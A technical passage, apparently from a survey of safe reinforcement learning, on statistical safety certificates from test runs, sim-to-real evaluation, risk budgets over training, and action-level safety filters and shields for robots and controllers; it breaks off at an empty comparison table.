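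During training, data from new episodes let the model partly follow a slow change in the machine, although the old data keep their full weight. This correction stops when training ends. One remedy is to add time to the model's inputs, so that the variance grows with the time since the last observation. The certificate would then eventually stop holding unless new data were collected. But this requires choosing a length-scale for time, which is an assumption about how fast the machine can change. A part that breaks suddenly would violate that assumption, just as a contact violates the assumption of smoothness in space.

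## Certificates from test runs

A certificate computed from a learned model is only as reliable as the model's error estimate. An engineer who distrusts that estimate can instead freeze the policy, run it for a number of new episodes, count the episodes that contain a violation, and compute an upper limit on the risk from that count. This calculation does not use a dynamics model or a kernel, and it does not depend on the number of state variables.

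The episodes must be independent and run under the same conditions. A simulator can reset before each episode, but on a real machine a motor can warm up during testing, making later episodes different from the first.

### From a count to a bound

If a policy has probability $p$ of a violation in each episode, it gets through $N$ episodes without one with probability $(1-p)^N$. To claim that the risk is below $p$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the tester needs enough runs that any policy with a risk of $p$ or more would get through with probability at most δ:

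$$(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Since $0.9^{29}$ is 0.047, 29 clean runs are enough to certify a risk below 10%. Certifying a risk below 1% takes 299 clean runs, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. For a small risk limit $p$, the number of clean runs needed is roughly $3/p$.

In the junction problem, SafePILCO deployed at most 15 policies per learning run, for one episode each. Certifying just one of those policies by counting would take about twice as many episodes as all of the deployments together, even if 29 runs were enough.

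When some runs contain violations, the usual choice is the *Clopper–Pearson bound*. For $k$ violations in $N$ runs, it is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}p^i(1-p)^{N-i} = \delta.$$

If the risk were any higher, a count of $k$ or lower would have a probability below δ. The table shows how many runs are needed at 95% confidence.

| Violations in the test | Runs for a risk below 10% | Runs for a risk below 1% |
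|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 773 |
| 5 | 103 | 1,049 |

The shortest test is also the hardest for a good policy to pass. A policy with a true risk of 5% is well within a 10% tolerance, but it completes 29 runs without a violation only 23% of the time. With 103 runs and up to five violations allowed, it passes 59% of the time. The number of runs needed rises quickly as the observed failure rate nears the limit. To certify a risk below 5% at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) requires 45 runs with no failures, 306 with ten, and 2,275 with a hundred, which is an observed failure rate of 4.4%.

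The 95% means that a policy that is too risky has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a policy that passed is safe. Belzner and Wirsing (2021) compute that probability in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*. They start by treating every risk between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then update this distribution with the counts of safe and unsafe episodes. After 28 safe episodes and no unsafe ones, the probability that the risk is below 10% is 95%. The two approaches almost agree here, but the Bayesian figure depends on the starting distribution.

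### Deciding when to stop

The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Computing the bound after every episode and stopping as soon as it falls below the limit gives a bad policy many chances to pass. With a limit of 10%, a policy whose true risk is exactly 10% would pass within 89 episodes about 11% of the time, more than twice the intended 5%. *AnyRank* (2026), which compares several robot policies while testing is under way, also warns that flexible stopping produces too many false positives unless the test corrects for it.

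Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use a test that the tester can stop at any time. It works like a series of bets against the claim "the risk is at least 10%". The tester starts with one unit of wealth. In a simple version, each clean run multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and each violation multiplies it by 0.55. If the risk is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the wealth has no tendency to grow, and if the risk is higher, the wealth tends to shrink. By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20. A tester who sees it reach 20 can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence, however often they have checked.

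With these stakes, approval takes 62 clean runs, compared with 29 in the fixed test. Betting the maximum would reduce this to 29, but a single violation would then lose the whole stake. The best stake depends on the true risk, which the tester does not know.

### Testing several candidates

A search usually produces more than one candidate, and each test is another chance for a false approval. If ten policies each have a risk of exactly 10% and each gets 29 runs, the probability that at least one passes is 38%. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, is to test each of $m$ candidates at $\delta/m$ instead of $\delta$. This raises the requirement from 29 clean runs per candidate to 51 for ten candidates and 73 for a hundred. The total number of runs rises much more, because every candidate needs its own fresh runs.

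The number of candidates SafePILCO will propose is not known in advance. A tester could give the $j$-th candidate the share $\delta/(j(j+1))$, since these shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the list grows. The first candidate would then need 36 clean runs and the tenth would need 74.

If the candidates have a natural order, no correction for multiple tests is needed. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) test a list of options in an order fixed beforehand, each at the full δ, and stop at the first one that fails. The first unsafe option on the list passes with probability at most δ, and later options are tested only if it passes, so the probability of approving any unsafe option is at most δ. An engineer could order frozen policies from most cautious to fastest and use the last one that passed. But if the first policy fails, the procedure approves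 nothing.

Fresh runs also remove the bias that comes from optimising and checking a policy with the same model, because the search has never seen them. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, build this separation into a learning algorithm. Their constraint limits the probability that the total discounted cost of a trajectory exceeds a budget. After the search has chosen a candidate, the algorithm runs

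$$M = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln(2m/\delta)}{\rho^2} \right\rceil$$

new episodes for each of $m$ constraints, where ρ is a safety margin chosen by the designer. It accepts the candidate only if the observed violation rate is at most ε − ρ/2, and otherwise returns "unresolved". With one constraint, ε = 0.10, ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this means 2,952 episodes and an observed rate of at most 7.5%. A policy with a true risk of 5% or less then passes with probability at least 95%.

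The formula is convenient for proofs because it holds at every level of risk, but it requires more runs than necessary when the risk is low. An exact binomial test could distinguish a risk of 5% from one of 10% with roughly 400 runs at the same error rates. Lu and Yi also say that the search may find only a local optimum and that its candidate is not guaranteed to pass.

Another method, for systems with a finite number of states and actions, needs no correction for the number of policies. It estimates the transition probabilities for each state and action, surrounds each estimate with a confidence region, and computes the highest violation probability consistent with these regions. If the regions contain the true probabilities, the bound holds for every policy in the class at once, including one chosen after looking at the data. In a simulated power network with 14 nodes and a battery, where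 the tolerance was 15%, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500 samples per state and action. With 5,000 samples, it found the best available policy in all 60. However, the method requires the ability to sample any action in any state on request, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible on a physical machine.

### Real runs or simulated runs

A test on the real system exposes it to the risk that the test is meant to measure. The test needs about $3/p$ runs, so a policy whose risk is right at the limit would cause about three violations in a full test, whether that limit is 10% or 0.1%. A tester who allows no violations can stop at the first one, so each rejected policy causes one accident. An accident is a nuisance when an arm is stacking foam blocks but unacceptable when two cars meet at a junction. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) gives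 time, money and hardware wear as further reasons why real trials are scarce.

Simulated runs take few resources and do no harm, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator rather than the real system. If the simulator is the learned dynamics model, counting simulated violations is another way to estimate $Q(\theta)$, and the estimate is still subject to the full model error.

One sensible compromise is to screen candidate policies with the model, then use the real system to certify those that pass. SafePILCO's check kept collisions within the tolerance in the junction problem, so testing only screened policies would probably cause far fewer accidents, and the final bound would not depend on the model.

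Other methods combine real and simulated results in a single bound. Chen and Weng review one that assumes a limit on the difference between simulator and reality and adds it to the simulated bound. The result is valid only if the assumed limit is correct, and it is loose if the limit is cautious. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) measures the difference by running some tests in matching real and simulated conditions. For example, if the simulator gives a violation rate of 3% over many runs, and 100 matched pairs contain six real violations and four simulated ones, the corrected estimate is 3% + 2% = 5%. The interval around this estimate is narrow when the simulator is wrong by nearly the same amount each time. But the tester has to reproduce each real test in the simulator, which may be impossible.

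Chen and Weng's own method uses simulators only to decide how much to bet. Before each real run, a bank of simulators predicts the result, and those with better earlier predictions have more influence on the stake. Only the real result changes the wealth, so the certificate is valid even if every simulator is wrong, although bad simulators make it wider. In tests on synthetic data and real robots, the certificate was about 52% narrower than those of competing methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real runs. Of these combinations, this one handles model error best, but it still requires real runs, during which an untested policy can break something.

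### Ten thousand runs per setting

GS and colleagues used simulation, which allowed very large samples. They consider a customer who buys a policy from a vendor and can only send it states and receive actions. An episode counts as a failure if the policy exceeds a safety budget or does not complete the task, so a policy cannot pass by giving up early. They ran 10,000 episodes for each policy in each setting and approved a policy if the upper bound at 90% confidence on its failure rate was at most 5%.

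Only two of twelve combinations of policy and simulated robot passed under ideal conditions. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of episodes, below the limit, but the test rejected it because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, above the limit. The bounds were tight enough to make most rejections clear. One policy had a safety failure rate of 99.9%, although it failed at the task in only 1.5% of episodes.

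The results also depend heavily on what counts as a violation. The most successful learner adjusts a penalty to keep the *average* cost per episode below 25, but GS and colleagues allowed each episode to cost up to 100. For a simulated robot that had to reach a goal, the average upper bound across nine settings with small adversarial disturbances was 3.3% with a limit of 100 per episode and 47.5% with a limit of 25. The learner's constraint applies only to the expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed 25.

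### Deploy, refuse or abstain

Running a large test for every new policy is slow, even in a simulator. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a program to predict whether a policy is safe and uses a set of already tested policies to correct the program's errors. The tasks are a simulated paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of operating scenarios, which include sensor noise, delays and drift.

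The program first searches for the conditions in which a new policy starts to fail. It uses a Gaussian process to choose scenarios near those conditions, with extra weight on scenarios likely to occur in operation. This takes about 152 simulated runs, roughly half as many as two competing methods need. A small neural network then turns the results into a predicted risk $\hat{p}$.

The correction comes from 500 other policies, each tested on fresh scenarios. For each of them, the program computes the error $\max(0, y - \hat{p})$, where $y$ is 1 for an unsafe policy and 0 for a safe one. It sorts these errors and takes the 451st smallest, $q$, so that about 90% of the errors are no larger. The decision for a new policy is then:

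- deploy if $\hat{p} + q \le 0.05$;
- refuse if $\hat{p} > 0.05$;
- abstain otherwise, and leave the plant to a conventional controller.

Unsafe policies made up 4.4% of those this rule approved, compared with 8.6% for the best baseline, which used an ensemble of neural networks. The rule reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies, compared with 79.8% for the baseline. The rate of wrong approvals rose to 16.4% when the rule could not abstain, so a large part of the benefit comes from leaving doubtful cases to the old controller.

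The theorem guarantees something weaker than this measured rate. A policy drawn at random from the pool has at most a 10% probability of being both unsafe *and* approved. If the rule approved only one policy in five, half of the approved policies could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the new policy is comparable to the 500 others. Jang and colleagues list selection of policies as a violation of this assumption, so the guarantee does not apply to a policy that a search picked because it looked safe.

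This approach depends on simulation. Jang and colleagues consider the errors in the safety labels small when each policy is run on at least 500 scenarios, which means at least 250,000 episodes for the 500 policies. An episode in the paper mill lasts eight hours, so running that many on one real machine would take more than 200 years.

### Reusing the runs that shaped the certificate

The *scenario approach* allows the same runs to shape a certificate and to support its bound, at a price for every fitted parameter. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use it to fit a boundary around the states from which a policy is likely to stay safe. With $d$ fitted parameters and $k$ violations in $N$ trajectories, the bound $p$ has to satisfy

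$$\binom{k+d-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+d-1}\binom{N}{i}p^i(1-p)^{N-i}\le\delta.$$

For $d = 1$, this is the Clopper–Pearson bound. With ten parameters and no violations, certifying a risk below 10% at 95% confidence takes 154 runs, as many as an ordinary test with nine violations. For the 305 parameters of PILCO's cart-and-pole policy, the formula would require more than 3,000 runs. The theorem would not apply anyway, because it covers convex optimisation problems and policy search is generally not convex. Freezing the policy and collecting 29 new runs requires far less data.

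Prashant and Easwaran used 1,000 simulated trajectories to bound the probability of a violation at 99.9% confidence. For a four-legged robot, the lower and upper limits were 11% and 41%, and further training from states near the boundary lowered them to 9% and 18%. For the cart and pole, the limits fell from 21% and 48% to 10% and 15%. These figures come from a shortened formula that omits part of the bound. With one parameter and no violations, the shortened formula gives a risk of zero after any number of runs, whereas the full formula gives 0.7% after 1,000.

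The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) objects that scenario guarantees contain two layers of probability. Even when the bound is correct, it allows a small share of violations, and these may be the most serious ones. The objection applies to every method that only counts violations, because a scratch and a wrecked machine count the same.

### Certifying the training data

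Haroon and Fleming use a fixed set of recorded trajectories instead of running the policy. They train a program to rank the trajectories by safety, using comparisons between short clips. They choose a threshold by checking 200 randomly drawn trajectories against the cost budget, then train a policy to imitate the trajectories above the threshold. They certify that at most 25% of the selected trajectories exceed the budget, and the chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 10%.

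The certificate is available before any policy exists, and obtaining it puts no machine at risk. But it describes the training data, and a policy trained on safe data can still be unsafe. For a simulated swimming robot, 14.5% of the selected trajectories exceeded the cost budget of 20, within the limit of 25%, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9. Even when the policy imitated only trajectories within the budget, its average cost was 36.8. Small errors in imitation can lead the robot to states that do not appear in the recorded trajectories.

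The data still matter a great deal. The complete procedure produced policies within the budget on 12 of 15 tasks but could issue a certificate for only four. Haroon and Fleming also ran the finished policies and counted violations. Across all tasks, the resulting Clopper–Pearson bound on the probability of exceeding the budget was 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated all the data. They call this bound the stronger statement about an individual policy.

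The experiments show that a procedure can keep false certificates rare even when the certificates it issues are unreliable. On one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to limit its speed. Fewer than 1% of repeated random checks led to a certificate, so the procedure easily met its 10% limit on false certificates, even though every certificate it issued was false.

### When conditions change

Test runs bound the risk only under the conditions tested. Suppose 29 clean runs on a dry floor bound a robot's risk there at 10%, and 10% of its later episodes take place on a wet floor, where nobody has tested it. In the worst case it fails every time on the wet floor, so the bound on its overall risk is 0.9 × 10% + 10% = 19%. With 2,995 clean runs on the dry floor, the bound would still be 10.1%, because only tests on a wet floor can reduce the 10% added by wet-floor episodes.

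The actual loss can be severe. In tests by GS and colleagues, a policy's failure rate rose from 2.9% of episodes under ideal conditions to 38.9% when random noise of 5% of the sensor range disturbed its readings. Noise of 10% in its motor commands made almost no difference. For Jang and colleagues, wrong approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when operating conditions differed from the assumed ones by 10%, and to 19.4% at a 30% difference. Repeatedly updating the correction with new data reduced the last figure to 9.2%, but by then the plant would already be operating under the new conditions.

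A certificate can cover a range of deployment conditions if the engineer can sample from them. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) draw environments at random and run the frozen policy many times in each. They compute a lower bound on the policy's performance in each environment, then combine these bounds into a guarantee for a new environment drawn the same way. Their introductory example uses 250 environments with 1,000 runs each, at 99% confidence.

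The number of environments tested limits such a guarantee, however many runs each one gets. If the policy met the requirement in all 250, the zero-violation formula would still only bound its failure rate in new environments at 1.8%. The guarantee also covers only new environments from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so tests in 250 warehouses don't certify a robot for a hospital.

The count from the test runs applies only to the frozen policy that was tested, so changing the policy means the certificate no longer applies, just as changing the environment does. SafePILCO updates its policy after every episode on the real system, so each new policy would need its own test.

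## Avoiding violations over a whole training run

Suppose each policy deployed during a training run passes its check at ε = 0.10 and has a true risk of exactly 10%. If the deployments are independent, the chance of at least one violation in ten deployments is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Over the 15 deployments allowed in the junction problem, it is 79%. To keep the total risk over ten deployments to 10%, each deployment can have a risk of only about 1%.

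The deployments in one run are not independent, because each policy comes from a model fitted to much of the same data. An error that makes one policy unsafe will often make the next one unsafe too. Violations then cluster in a few runs and more runs have none, although the average is still one violation per ten deployments. A designer can't rely on this clustering, but if the tolerances of the individual deployments add up to 10%, the risk of any violation during the run is at most 10%, by the union bound.

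The designer can use equal shares only if the number of deployments is known in advance. Otherwise, the designer can give the $j$-th deployment a tolerance of $\varepsilon/(j(j+1))$, the same shrinking shares as for tests of successive candidates. With ε = 0.10, the first deployment gets 5% and the tenth 0.09%. This favours the earliest policies, which come from the poorest models and are the hardest to approve.

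In theory, a stricter tolerance requires little extra distance from the limit. For a 50-step episode with a single limit, SafePILCO's product of per-step safety probabilities reaches 90% if the predicted state stays 2.9 standard deviations from the limit at every step, and 99% if it stays 3.5 away. But the 99% figure depends on the far tail of a distribution that is only approximately Gaussian. Early in training, the standard deviations are also large, so the system may not have room for the extra distance.

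Some guarantees of "zero violation" still allow unsafe events during training. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs satisfies the constraints. These constraints limit the expected cost, either over an episode or at a single step. If a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1 per episode, a run of 1,000 episodes can contain about 100 collisions and still count as having zero violation.

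### The first data

SafePILCO begins with random actions, before it has a model to check them with. Some random pushes are safe for a pendulum that hangs straight down, but random actions may crash a flying drone in its first episode. Changing the tolerance ε doesn't reduce this risk, because ε applies only to policies that the program has checked.

Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, build the data set before reinforcement learning starts. They score each state with a *safety index*, which in its simplest form is

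$$\phi = d_{\min} - d - k\,\dot d.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $\dot d$ is its rate of change, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest acceptable distance and $k$ is a chosen time. The index is positive if the system would come too close within $k$ seconds at its present speed. For a car 15 metres from a wall and approaching at 20 metres per second, with $k = 1$ second and $d_{\min} = 0$, the index is 5, so the state counts as dangerous before the car hits the wall. During learning, each action must either bring the index to zero or below or reduce it by a fixed amount, and the program changes any action that would do neither.

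This rule works only if some available action satisfies it. Zhao and colleagues lay a grid over the state space, find an action at each grid point that increases $\dot d$ by enough, and record the result. They prove that, with a fine enough grid and a suitable $k$, every state between the grid points also has an acceptable action with high probability. In simulated control tasks, there were almost no violations during learning.

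The method needs a recorded transition from every grid point, including states where the system is moving fast close to obstacles. This is easy in a simulator, but collecting the data on a real machine could be more dangerous than the training it is meant to protect. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of points by 16 when there are four state variables. The proof also assumes a deterministic system, noise-free measurements and a bounded state space in which some action can always increase $\dot d$.

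It is usually simpler to collect the first data with a controller already known to be safe, as the ensemble-based method described earlier does. The data then cover only the states that controller visits, and the learner has to find a safe way to reach others.

### Starting from a safe policy

SafeOpt, the tuning algorithm that Fiedler and colleagues tested, starts from at least one controller setting known to be safe. Each result makes the predictions nearby more precise, so the set of trusted settings grows. The same idea works with a dynamics model. In the one-observation example from the background section, the predictive variance is about 0.10 at 0.3 length-scales from the observation and 0.64 at one length-scale. A policy that goes slightly beyond the recorded states may therefore pass a check that a policy going further would fail, and the data it collects make it possible for the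 next policy to go a little further.

A safe starting policy can also break SafePILCO's deadlock, in which no candidate policy passes the check. The learner can run the safe policy, or an approved variation of it, to collect data at the edge of what the model covers. Lowering the tolerance from 10% to 1% to protect the whole run makes this deadlock more likely.

The drawback is that the learner can reach only policies connected to the starting one by a chain of safe steps. At the junction, the first car can safely cross well before the second car or well after it, but the policies in between cause a collision. A learner that starts with a policy of waiting may therefore never find the policy of crossing first.

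Li and colleagues analyze how much a safe starting policy helps when the system has a finite number of states and actions. Their algorithm uses optimistic estimates of the reward, which encourage exploration, and pessimistic estimates of the cost, which keep each policy within the limit. The starting policy must be *strictly* safe, with a cost below the limit, because that margin allows the learner to explore. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of a collision and the starting policy has a 2% chance. The learner could pick 8% of its episodes at random and run an untested policy in them. Even if that policy always crashed, the overall risk would be 0.92 × 2% + 0.08 × 100%, or about 9.8%.

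Their algorithm is more systematic than this, but the example shows why a strictly safe policy is so valuable and how little an expected-cost guarantee may mean for a single episode. The gap between the learned policy and the best safe one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ here is the number of episodes, so halving the gap takes four times as many episodes.

If the learner knows a strictly safe policy but not its cost, it can first estimate the cost without breaking any constraint. If it knows no such policy, it has to find one by trial and error, and Li and colleagues then guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant, however long learning continues. They suggest that such a policy is often available in practice. For a self-driving car, it could be a cautious rule-based controller with a strict speed limit.

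### Limiting each policy update

Mestres and colleagues do not keep a list of trusted policies. They limit how far each update can move the current one. Let $V(\theta)$ be the amount by which a policy exceeds its constraint, so that a policy with $V(\theta) \le 0$ is safe. An ordinary learner would change the parameters in the direction that improves the reward fastest. Their method takes the direction $\xi$ closest to that one which also satisfies

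$$\alpha V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^\top \xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0,$$

and then moves the parameters by $h\,\xi$. For a safe policy, the first term is negative and acts as an allowance. The second term measures how quickly the direction uses up the allowance. The third penalises large steps, for which the gradient is a poor guide. The designer chooses the positive numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $h$.

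For example, a policy might have one parameter, a safety margin of 0.05 ($V = -0.05$) and a gradient of 0.5, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $h = 0.5$. If optimizing for reward alone gave $\xi = 1$, the condition would cut this to 0.09, and the update would reduce the margin from 0.05 to about 0.03. In general, if $V$ and its gradient are exact and the steps are small enough, each update uses up at most the fraction $\alpha h$ of the remaining margin, so a safe policy stays safe through any number of updates.

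In practice, the program estimates $V$ and its gradient from $N$ episodes run with the current policy. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe and the estimates are correct on average, then throughout $K$ updates

$$V(\theta) \le r + \frac{r^2}{2\alpha(\beta - Lh)}$$

with probability at least $1 - K\delta$. Here $r$ is the sampling error that the designer allows, $\delta$ is the chance that the estimates in one update miss this accuracy, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient of $V$ can change. Biased estimates make the bound larger. A designer who wants the original constraint to hold exactly can tighten it in advance by the amount on the right-hand side. If the first policy is unsafe, its excess shrinks by at least the fraction $\alpha h$ per update until it reaches about this level.

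When no direction satisfies the condition, the program takes a step that only reduces the estimated violation. Learning therefore continues where SafePILCO would stop, but the current policy can still run in the meantime.

The number of episodes that the theorem requires is enormous. For a policy with $n$ parameters, one of its conditions is

$$N \ge \frac{2nB^2\ln(4n/\delta)}{r^2},$$

where $B$ limits the size of each gradient entry estimated from a single episode. The humanoid's squatting policy is a neural network with more than 160,000 parameters. With $B = 1$, $r = 0.05$ and δ = 0.001, the formula asks for about 2.7 billion episodes per update. In the experiment, each update used 4,096 segments of 24 time steps, although a full episode lasts 500 steps.

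Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the conditions on the number of episodes and the step size, and that they have no tight limits on the bias of their estimates. They also describe the guarantees as loose compared with the safety they achieved. For example, $\alpha h$ was 0.00001 in the squatting task, so the theory would guarantee only a 6% reduction in an initial violation over roughly 6,000 updates. For the drone, $\alpha h$ was 0.015, which would halve an initial violation about every 46 updates.

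The experiments therefore test the algorithm rather than the theorem. Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, with a tolerance of 10% per episode. While squatting, the robot had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground, and while crawling, it had to keep its base and head no higher than 0.2 metres. While walking, it had to stay within limits on height and tilt and keep its centre of pressure within the area of support under its feet. With the same task reward, the method violated the constraints much less often than PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, and earned a similar reward in the walking task.

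On the squatting task, the new method was safer than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard learners that limit an expected cost. It performed better than CPO and very similarly to PPO-Lagrangian. As in the SafePILCO experiments, a fixed penalty with a well-chosen weight did about as well as the new method. The new method's advantage is again that nobody has to find the weight, though it has settings of its own.

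The drone, a small Crazyflie, had to reach a hover target that changed every five seconds while some obstacles moved towards it. At a tolerance of 5%, its violation rate stayed low throughout training. PPO with safety penalties earned more reward but was less safe, and stronger penalties made its training unstable. The trained policies then ran on the real humanoid and drone without further learning. The drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

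All the learning took place in simulation, which the method practically requires. Even if every policy meets a 10% tolerance exactly, the 4,096 full episodes used for one update would include about 400 with a violation. Limiting the updates keeps each policy near the tolerance, but a real robot would have broken many times before training ended.

### Checking each action

A pre-deployment check has to predict a whole episode before it starts. A program can instead check each action that any policy proposes just before using it, from the state the system has reached. It then has to predict only whether the system could still get to safety after that action.

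Avoiding violations over a whole training run requires a backup policy with an invariant set inside the safe set. For a car, the backup policy might be full braking, and the invariant set might be the states in which the car is stopped with the brakes on. A state is *recoverable* if the proposed action, followed by the backup policy, brings the system into the invariant set within N steps without a violation.

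Suppose a car is 15 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second. It can slow down by 8 metres per second every second or speed up by 2, and the program chooses an action every half second. The learned policy proposes accelerating. Half a second later, the car would be 9.75 metres from the wall at 11 metres per second, and braking would stop it in 7.6 metres, so the program allows the action. The policy then proposes accelerating again. This would leave the car 4 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 9 metres, so the program rejects the action and brakes. The car stops about 2 metres from the wall.

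The rejection is harmless because, before allowing the first action, the program verified that braking would work from the resulting state. At every step, the allowed action leaves a working escape, which the program uses as soon as it can't verify a new one. If the model is perfect, the system stays safe for as long as it runs, whatever the learned policy proposes.

Checking each action prevents the end-of-episode problem described earlier, where a car could finish in a safe state but too close to a wall to stop. Learning also no longer stops when an action is refused, because the backup policy acts instead and the program still records what happens.

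### The predictive safety filter

A fixed backup policy may be more cautious than necessary. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) use a *predictive safety filter*, which computes a new escape at every time step.

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a plan of N actions that respects all constraints and ends in a known terminal safe set, where a simple controller can keep the system safe. Among such plans, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposal.
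3. If it finds a plan, it applies the first action. This is the learner's own action whenever that action is safe.
4. If it finds none, it solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter, because the rest of the previous plan shows that a solution exists. It keeps shortening the horizon until it finds a full-length plan again or the system reaches the terminal set.

Koller and colleagues' planner also ends each plan in a region where a backup policy works, but the filter can be combined with any learning algorithm, which handles the task itself. The filter only has to keep the system safe, which is usually easier than controlling it well.

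Because the model is imperfect, the plan must leave room for errors. The filter shrinks the limits on the $i$-th planned state by the fraction

$$a_i = a\,\frac{1-\rho^{i/2}}{1-\rho^{1/2}}.$$

The designer chooses $a$. The number $\rho$, which is below 1, describes how well feedback could correct a deviation from the plan. A smaller $\rho$ means faster correction and less shrinking. The filter also plans only through states and actions where the model's uncertainty is small enough. PILCO's cost can favour uncertain regions, but the filter lets the system enter them only gradually, as new data make the model more certain near their edges.

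By the main theorem, for any $a$ there is some positive limit on the model error below which the filter works. If the error stays within that limit and the first planning problem has a solution, the system satisfies its constraints at all future times with at least the probability that the error bound is valid. Risk does not accumulate from episode to episode because the system has no random noise and one error bound covers every step. But if the bound is invalid, it may be wrong for the whole run. The theorem also does not give the size of the permitted error. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest setting the limit by simulation, lowering it until every test run satisfies the constraints.

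The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down at 0° to upright at 180° without going below −60° or above 185°. The initial data covered only states near the bottom. The terminal set was in the same region and contained low-speed states within 30° of hanging straight down, where the pendulum needs no control. With $a = 0.02$, $\rho = 0.99$ and plans of 20 steps, the limits shrank by 2% at the first planned step and 38% at the last. With these settings, a plan of more than 57 steps would have had no room left.

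After eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, the pendulum reached the upright position without a violation. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner broke the constraints. The experiment demonstrates learning from safe initial data well, but only on one small system with two state variables.

### A risk budget for every time step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) returns to a fixed backup policy and combines it with PILCO's Gaussian-process predictions. Its *shield* starts from the measured state and predicts the effect of the proposed action followed by $N$ steps of the backup policy. It draws an ellipsoid with a radius of $z$ standard deviations around each predicted mean. If every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant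 set, the shield allows the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts for that step.

The radius $z$ depends on a tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ for each time step. A state is *$\varepsilon_t$-recoverable* if the recovery succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon_t$. The theorem requires that

- the backup policy keeps the system in the invariant set once it is there;
- the system starts in that set, and the set lies inside the safe set;
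- the tolerances for all steps add up to ε.

The system then stays safe for the whole period with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof combines the escape argument from the car example with the union bound. With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, the guarantee is 98% for a 200-step episode and 90% for a 1,000-step episode.

A whole training run needs a much smaller tolerance per step than a single episode does. Over 100 episodes of 200 steps, tolerances of 0.0001 add up to 2, which guarantees nothing. Keeping the probability of any violation during the run to at most 10% requires a tolerance of 0.000005 per step. Goodall and Belardinelli also allow tolerances that shrink in proportion to $1/(t+1)^2$, so their sum stays below ε however long the run lasts. With their formula and ε = 0.10, the ellipsoids at step 20,000 would have a radius of about 6.6 standard deviations, compared with 3.7 for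 a constant tolerance of 0.0001. Larger ellipsoids take no longer to compute, but no realistic amount of data can confirm that a prediction is still Gaussian that far from its mean.

A guarantee with no time limit also requires bounded disturbances, which Goodall and Belardinelli assume. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) guarantee safety only for a fixed number of steps, because unbounded noise eventually pushes the system out of any bounded safe set. For example, suppose a controller returns the system exactly to its target at every step, and only Gaussian noise moves it away. If the limits are four standard deviations from the target, the chance of a violation is 0.006% per step, but after about 11,000 steps, at least one violation is more likely than not.

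The shield's test is also weaker than the definition of a recoverable state, because it checks each predicted step separately, while the definition requires the entire recovery to succeed. In the worst case, the risks of 20 predicted steps add up, so a tolerance of 0.01% per step becomes 0.2% for the whole recovery. Over a 200-step episode, the total risk would then be 40% instead of 2%. The real figure is probably much lower because the predicted steps of one recovery are strongly related, but the proof does not establish this.

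Goodall and Belardinelli checked the Gaussian assumption with 5,000 sampled trajectories per task. The predictions for the cart and pole passed most of their statistical tests. In the first obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of 21 time steps failed at least one test, mostly because the distributions were lopsided. With so many samples, even a harmless deviation can cause a failure. But the shield depends on the outermost 0.01% of the distribution, where an average of only 0.5 of the 5,000 trajectories would be expected to fall.

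The table compares the shield with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in five of the ten simulated tasks. Each entry gives the return and the measured probability of staying safe at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
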